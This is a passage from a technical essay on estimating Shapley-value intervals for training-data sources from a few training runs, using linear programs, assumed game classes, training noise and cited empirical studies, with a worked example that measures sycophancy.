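| Learned network | Hundreds of sampled coalitions | Sampling error plus a term that the developer cannot measure |
| k-additive fit | Usually at least one run per parameter | No known guarantee for sampled coalitions |
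| Gaussian process | Solo, leave-one-out and full runs, preferably more | Probability under the fitted model |
| DU-Shapley | Value depends on one quantity, such as the amount of data | Error vanishes as the number of sources grows |
| Small coalitions | Many cheap runs | Correlation with sampled scores in past tests |
| In-Run Data Shapley | One run, with test texts chosen in advance | Approximation error at each step of that run |

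All the retraining methods treat a measured value as exact, although a second run on the same data would give a slightly different one.

The kinds can be combined. Suppose a proxy model puts the value of role-play dialogues and customer-service transcripts together at 0.42, and that it differs from the large model by at most 0.02 on the five runs they share. The developer can add two inequalities to the linear programs:

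0.40 ≤ v(12) ≤ 0.44

With only five runs and monotone submodularity, the role-play dialogues scored between 0.175 and 0.30 and the transcripts between 0.125 and 0.25. The new constraint lowers the upper ends to 0.245 and 0.195. The two solo values sum to 0.55, and under the new constraint the sources overlap by at least 0.11. Each source's contribution falls by at least that much when the other is added first, which happens in half of all orders, so its average contribution falls by at least 0.055. The lower ends do not move, because the remaining overlap could fall entirely on either source.

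An estimate can also be of an average over coalitions instead of a single coalition's value. If sampling suggests that the dialogues add between 0.15 and 0.25 on average to two other sources, that range can be added to the programs as a constraint, because the average is also linear in the missing values. In-run credit can't be used this way because it doesn't estimate any v(S).

An interval that depends on such a constraint is only as reliable as the constraint. If the game is monotone and submodular and the band for v(12) holds with 95 per cent probability, so does the new interval. With a 95 per cent band on each of the six pairs, the chance that all six hold could be as low as 70 per cent. If the errors are normal, the developer needs bands of about 2.6 standard deviations instead of 2 to be 95 per cent sure that all six hold.

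The programs sometimes have no solution. If the proxy had put the pair's value between 0.58 and 0.62, no subadditive game would fit, because the two solo values sum to only 0.55. Either the proxy is wrong or the sources reinforce each other, and a run on the pair would show which.

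## Whether the intervals can be trusted for trained models

When the linear programs have no solution, the developer knows that something is wrong. But a false assumption can go unnoticed, because the programs may still return an interval, even a narrow one.

Each interval is guaranteed to contain the true Shapley value if the game belongs to the assumed class and the known values are exact. If either condition fails, the true value may lie far outside the interval.

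### Interactions that cancel out

Suppose sources 1 and 2 are copies of each other, and including either or both raises a behaviour by 30 points. Sources 3 and 4 have no effect alone but together raise it by another 30 points. The solo values are 0.30, 0.30, 0 and 0, and the full run has value 0.60, so D = 0.

Without a surplus or an overlap, the superadditive and subadditive intervals both shrink to single points, at 0.30 for sources 1 and 2 and at 0 for sources 3 and 4. The true score of every source is 0.15, because sources 1 and 2, the two copies, split 0.30 equally, and sources 3 and 4 split another 0.30 equally.

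This game is neither superadditive nor subadditive, but the five runs do not show this. D is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions of two or more sources, and here a dividend of −0.30 cancels one of +0.30. A narrow interval may therefore mean that the sources hardly interact or that they interact strongly in opposite directions.

Monotonicity alone gives wider intervals, 0.125 to 0.375 for each copy and 0 to 0.25 for each of the other two, and these contain the true scores. When D = 0, both superadditivity and subadditivity require every coalition to be worth exactly the sum of its members' solo values. Six of the ten missing coalitions are not, so one more run would probably expose the problem.

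Partial cancellation is harder to notice. In the sycophancy example, suppose the role-play dialogues overlap by 0.15 with each of the customer-service transcripts and the forum advice, while the transcripts and the maths problems reinforce each other by 0.05. These interactions are consistent with all five runs. The dialogues then score 0.15, below their submodular interval of 0.175 to 0.30, and the maths problems score 0.125, above their upper limit of 0.10. A run without the maths problems would reveal the error, because agreement would fall by 15 points, more than the 10 points they added on their own.

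### Evidence on how real sources combine

Recent studies suggest that mixed interactions are common when the sources are varied. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open language models with known training mixtures. It sorted the data into eight domains and fitted a formula in which combining two domains can have the same effect as adding or removing training text. Code reinforced both scientific text and mathematics, with coefficients of 2.55 and 2.40, while mathematics and books interfered with each other. A developer whose sources included code, mathematics and books could therefore have both reinforcement and interference in the same game.

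These coefficients describe associations among existing models, whose mixtures vary in only a few ways. Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models on mixtures that their formula predicted to be good or bad, and the good ones did better than the bad ones on three tasks at two model sizes. But they chose these mixtures using the effects of single domains, so the experiment doesn't test how pairs of domains interact. Hamidieh and colleagues leave open whether the same pairs reinforce each other in fine-tuning.

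*Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) fitted a similar model to small training runs from RegMix, a method for choosing data mixtures. The fit kept 17 single-domain effects and 63 of the 136 possible interactions between pairs of domains. Some domains that looked weak alone were valuable in combination. But the shares in a mixture always add up to one, so a larger share for one domain leaves less for the others. If each domain has diminishing returns, an even split between two domains can beat the average of using each alone, even if neither makes the other more useful. An interaction in a mixture model is therefore weaker evidence of reinforcement than a positive dividend, which compares runs that add one source to another.

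The clearest experiment concerns model components. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a small language model: a gate on the attention output, an optimiser called Muon, extra normalisation, layers of specialised "experts", and a hybrid design that replaces most attention layers. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations, twice each. Muon and the hybrid design overlapped by about 0.024 nats of loss, while the experts and the extra normalisation reinforced each other by about 0.022. For comparison, the experts lowered the loss by 0.098 on average. Six of the ten pairs interacted by more than the margin for noise, with four reinforcing and two overlapping.

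If only pairs interacted, Sengupta's figures would be a real case of cancellation. The reinforcing pairs would add 0.065 nats in total and the overlapping pairs would remove 0.057, leaving D at about 0.009. A developer who assumed superadditivity would use the solo runs and the full run to bound Muon's Shapley value between 0.065 and 0.072, but the value would be 0.051. The interactions can't all be between pairs, though, because the gate alone would then raise the loss by 0.001, and Sengupta measured a fall of 0.019. The design also cannot separate the interaction of two changes from the interaction of the other three.

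Evidence on monotonicity is more favourable, at least when the metric is general performance. *REVELIO* (2025), which presents a system for estimating how demanding a person's task is, compared training on all sources with training on a single source in 42 pairings of source and test. Training on all sources was significantly better in 20 pairings and significantly worse in two, lowering the score by 0.057 and 0.065 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These comparisons include only single sources and the full set, so they could have missed violations of monotonicity involving other combinations of sources.

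Monotonicity is a much less safe assumption for a behaviour that some data increases and other data reduces. The mid-training data that Yang and colleagues tracked in SmolLM3 lowered the model's rate of giving up correct answers by 41 points, so the assumption is unsafe for that metric when a developer includes such a source.

### How the metric changes the class

The same trained models can form an additive game on one scale and a game outside all the convenient classes on another. Tamine and colleagues studied methods that train a model directly on comparisons between answers, one source after another, with the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They proved that if every stage reaches its exact optimum, each source changes the log-odds between two given answers by an amount that doesn't depend on the other sources. The game is therefore additive when measured in these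 log-odds, so the solo runs determine the value of every coalition.

A rate of agreement does not add up in the same way. In the sycophancy example, the four solo rates are 40, 35, 30 and 20 per cent. If the shifts in log-odds added up exactly and all prompts behaved alike, the full run would reach 96.6 per cent instead of the example's 70 per cent. The solo values sum to 0.85 and the full run would be worth 0.866, so D would be only 0.016.

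| Source | Superadditive interval | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, role-play dialogues | 0.300 to 0.312 | 0.292 |
| 2, customer-service transcripts | 0.250 to 0.262 | 0.249 |
| 3, forum advice | 0.200 to 0.212 | 0.207 |
| 4, maths problems | 0.100 to 0.112 | 0.117 |

Three of the four intervals miss their true values. Sources 1 and 2 gain 66 points together, more than the 55-point sum of their separate gains, because the rate climbs fastest in the middle of its range. The rate flattens near the top, so the dialogues add only 14 points to the other three sources. The intervals miss by at most 0.008, so a violation of the assumed class is not always serious.

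The training recipe matters as well as the metric. Under the sequential method, a copy of a source shifts the log-odds a second time. If the developer instead pools both copies in one stage, the optimum is the same as for one copy, and the copies overlap completely. Tamine and colleagues also stress that exact additivity is an idealisation, because real training stops short of the optimum.

Metrics with a floor can also hide overlap between sources. If every solo run scores zero and the full run doesn't, the sources appear to reinforce one another, even if they overlapped in what they taught and each was too small to lift the score off the floor. Small models often solve almost none of the problems in a benchmark, so Hamidieh and colleagues scored open-ended tasks by the probability the model gave the correct answer. Matlin and colleagues likewise warn that accuracy near chance limits attribution.

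A ceiling has the opposite effect. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* warns that SHAP games may not be superadditive. It gives uncorrelated models in an ensemble as a case where superadditivity holds, but that can't be right if the value is accuracy. Three independent classifiers that are each correct 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions reach 97.2 per cent by majority vote. Measured from a baseline of 50 per cent, each is worth 0.40 alone, so superadditivity would require the three together to be worth at least 1.20, but they are worth only 0.472.

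### Variation between training runs

The second condition is that the known values are exact. A developer could meet it by defining v(S) as the result of a single run with a fixed random seed, but training noise could then put the game outside the assumed class. For example, a useless source might seem to lower the behaviour because the run that included it scored low by chance. If v(S) is instead the average over all possible seeds, the game is more likely to be monotone or submodular, but the developer has only noisy estimates of its values.

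The size of the noise depends on the metric. Sengupta found a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats in the loss between repeated runs of the same configuration. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a 300-million-parameter model when both the initial weights and the data order varied. Varying only the weights gave 0.0076 and varying only the order gave 0.0072, so fixing one of the two removes little of the noise.

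Measures of behaviour are usually noisier. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the seed. The scores varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points that the choice of 1,000 test questions would explain. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on tests of grammar, in 34 × 96 combinations of phenomenon and training set-up. The median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in a tenth of the cases the gap was 0.160 or more. A developer who has measured the noise on one behaviour should therefore not assume it is the same for another.

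Noise also makes small contributions hard to confirm. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, a study of how to pay contributors to open research contests, Zanolini and Le (2026) tested a rule that accepts any change whose run beats the current best. When the only change was a renamed variable, the rule accepted it 8 times out of 20.

Some of the error comes from the test rather than the training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine finished models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between evaluations. One of the tests had only 30 questions. The developer can reduce this error without retraining by using more prompts and averaging several answers to each. Measuring the noise from training requires more training runs. When those are unaffordable, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score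 varies over the last few checkpoints of one run. These checkpoints share their initial weights and most of their data, so they may not capture all the variation between seeds.

### Widening the interval

The lower end of the submodular interval depends on every known value. Written out in full, v(i) − O/2 is

½ v(i) + ½ v(N) − ½ × (sum of the other solo values)

An error of up to e in each of the n + 1 values can move the lower end by up to (n + 1)e/2. If e is 0.02, that is 0.05 for four sources and 0.11 for ten. The upper end is v(i), so it moves by at most e. The subadditive lower end can move further, by (n − 1 + 1/n)e, which is 0.065 for four sources.

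To be safe, the developer can calculate each end of the interval from the least favourable values. For the lower end, this means subtracting 0.02 from v(i) and v(N) and adding 0.02 to the other solo values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to uncertain predictions at the leaves of a decision tree. Each score is a weighted sum of these predictions, so its minimum uses the low end of every prediction with a positive weight and the high end of every prediction with a negative weight. With linear programs, the developer can enter the known values as ranges, and the solver will find the least favourable values within them.

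| Source | Submodular, exact values | Submodular, values within 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, role-play dialogues | 0.175 to 0.30 | 0.125 to 0.32 |
| 2, customer-service transcripts | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.075 to 0.27 |
| 3, forum advice | 0.075 to 0.20 | 0.025 to 0.22 |
| 4, maths problems | −0.025 to 0.10 | −0.075 to 0.12 |

The dialogues still rank above the maths problems, by 0.005, but the transcripts no longer do. If the errors were as large as 0.07, about what the low-resource fine-tuning study found, the lower end of the dialogues' interval would fall to zero.

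Extra runs narrow the interval but add their own errors. With the nine solo, leave-one-out and full runs, the linear programs bound the dialogues' score between 0.210 and 0.231. Even if the developer also knew the values of the six pairs exactly, errors of 0.02 in the nine runs could move that score by up to 0.025, which is more than the width of the interval. The ranking from those nine runs therefore needs values accurate to well under 0.02.

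These are worst cases, in which all the errors shift the result in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the submodular lower end has a standard deviation of σ√(n + 1)/2, which is 0.022 for σ = 0.02 and four sources. The surplus or overlap has a standard deviation of σ√(n + 1), or 0.045. The overlap of 0.25 in the sycophancy example is more than five times that, so noise is unlikely to explain it. A surplus of 0.03 could easily have the wrong sign, and the developer would then choose the wrong class.

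The developer also has to choose e large enough for all the ranges to hold at once. As with the bands from a proxy model, 95 per cent confidence with five normal errors requires an e of about 2.6 standard deviations. The widened interval then contains the true score with at least 95 per cent probability, provided that the game belongs to the assumed class.

Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, study another source of variation, which arises when data owners, such as hospitals, supply a fresh random sample of their records each time. Each draw produces a different game, so a hospital's Shapley value is random, and Jia and Pei estimate its mean and variance. The variance of the estimated mean is proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of independent draws. In their small example with three owners and two draws, the average scores are 2.25, 2.75 and 3.50, and the variances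 are 0.125, 1.125 and 2.0. The standard errors of the last two averages are 0.75 and 1.0, so two draws are not enough to rank those two owners.

Their method estimates a Shapley value from many coalitions in every draw. A developer with few runs can keep the repeated draws but train only the solo and full runs in each. They repeat these runs m times, with new samples and seeds, and calculate the submodular interval each time. The interval's ends are linear in the known values, so the average of the m lower ends is the lower end for the average game, and their spread gives a standard error. The assumption of submodularity also becomes easier to defend, because it only has to hold for the average game.

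### Testing the bounds on fully trained games

No published test seems to measure how often these intervals contain the true score in games whose coalitions have all been trained. Such a test would need no training, because the shapiq package of Muschalik and colleagues includes all 1,024 coalition values for each of 450 suitable games. In 270 of these, the players are ten datasets of increasing size, and the games are based on three tabular datasets and three kinds of tree-based model. In the other 180, the players are ten members of an ensemble.

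A researcher would hide every value except those of the solo and full runs, choose a class from the sign of D as a developer might, and calculate the intervals. The hidden values should not influence the choice of class. Comparing the intervals with the exact Shapley values would then give the share of players whose value falls inside their interval, the number of games in which all ten do, and the size of the misses. Coverage has to be 100 per cent in games that belong to the chosen class, so those games would only test whether the code is correct.

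The researcher should also report the width of the intervals, because a very wide interval can contain the true score without being useful. Suppose each of ten datasets alone does as well as all of them together. The overlap is nine times v(N), and the submodular interval for each dataset's score runs from −3.5 to 1 times v(N), although the score may be a tenth of v(N). Adding monotonicity narrows the interval to exactly a tenth of v(N) in this case, so the researcher should test the combined bounds as well.

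Even if the intervals have good coverage on tabular data, they may not have it for language models. A more relevant experiment would fine-tune a small language model on all 15 combinations of four sources, with five seeds each. Those 75 runs would measure coverage, training noise and the effect of changing the metric.

### What complete data still leaves hidden

Even a developer who had trained on every coalition without noise would lose information by reporting only Shapley values. The Shapley value and the leave-one-out difference belong to a family of rules called semivalues. *What Semivalues Cannot See* (Fried, 2026) shows that all the semivalues together determine only the total dividend, for each source and coalition size, of the coalitions of that size that include the source. These totals give n² − n + 1 separate numbers, while a complete game has 2^n − 1. The two counts are equal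 for three sources, but the semivalues determine only 13 numbers out of 15 for four sources and 91 out of 1,023 for ten.

The missing information is which sources interact with each other. Suppose four sources are worth 0.10 each on their own. In one game, sources 1 and 2 add a further 0.10 when both are present, and so do sources 3 and 4. In another, the interacting pairs are 1 and 3, and 2 and 4. Each source has one partner in either game, so every Shapley value is 0.15 in both. The solo runs, the leave-one-out runs and the full run also give the same results in both. But removing sources 1 and 2 together lowers the behaviour by 0.30 in the first game and by 0.40 in the second.

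Both games are supermodular, so assuming supermodularity would not help to tell them apart. Fried proves more generally that different supermodular games can have identical semivalues when there are four or more players. This matters for payment as well as for filtering, because four data owners, unlike three, could change which of them complement one another without changing anyone's payment.

Nobody knows how much of a real data game is hidden in this way. Fried measured the visible share in stylised ten-player games and found 99.6 per cent for sharing the cost of an airport runway but 8.9 per cent for random games. Fried expects data markets to be closer to the random end, but did not measure any. For training data, the visible share may be higher than Fried expects, because a game whose values depend only on the number of sources is fully visible, and the amount of data often matters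 a great deal.

Reporting interactions between pairs of sources recovers some of the missing information. With four or five sources, a developer can reconstruct the whole game from the interactions for every pair, averaged separately for each size of coalition the pair joins. With ten sources, this would require interactions among groups of up to five. A developer who plans to remove two sources can more simply train one model without both.
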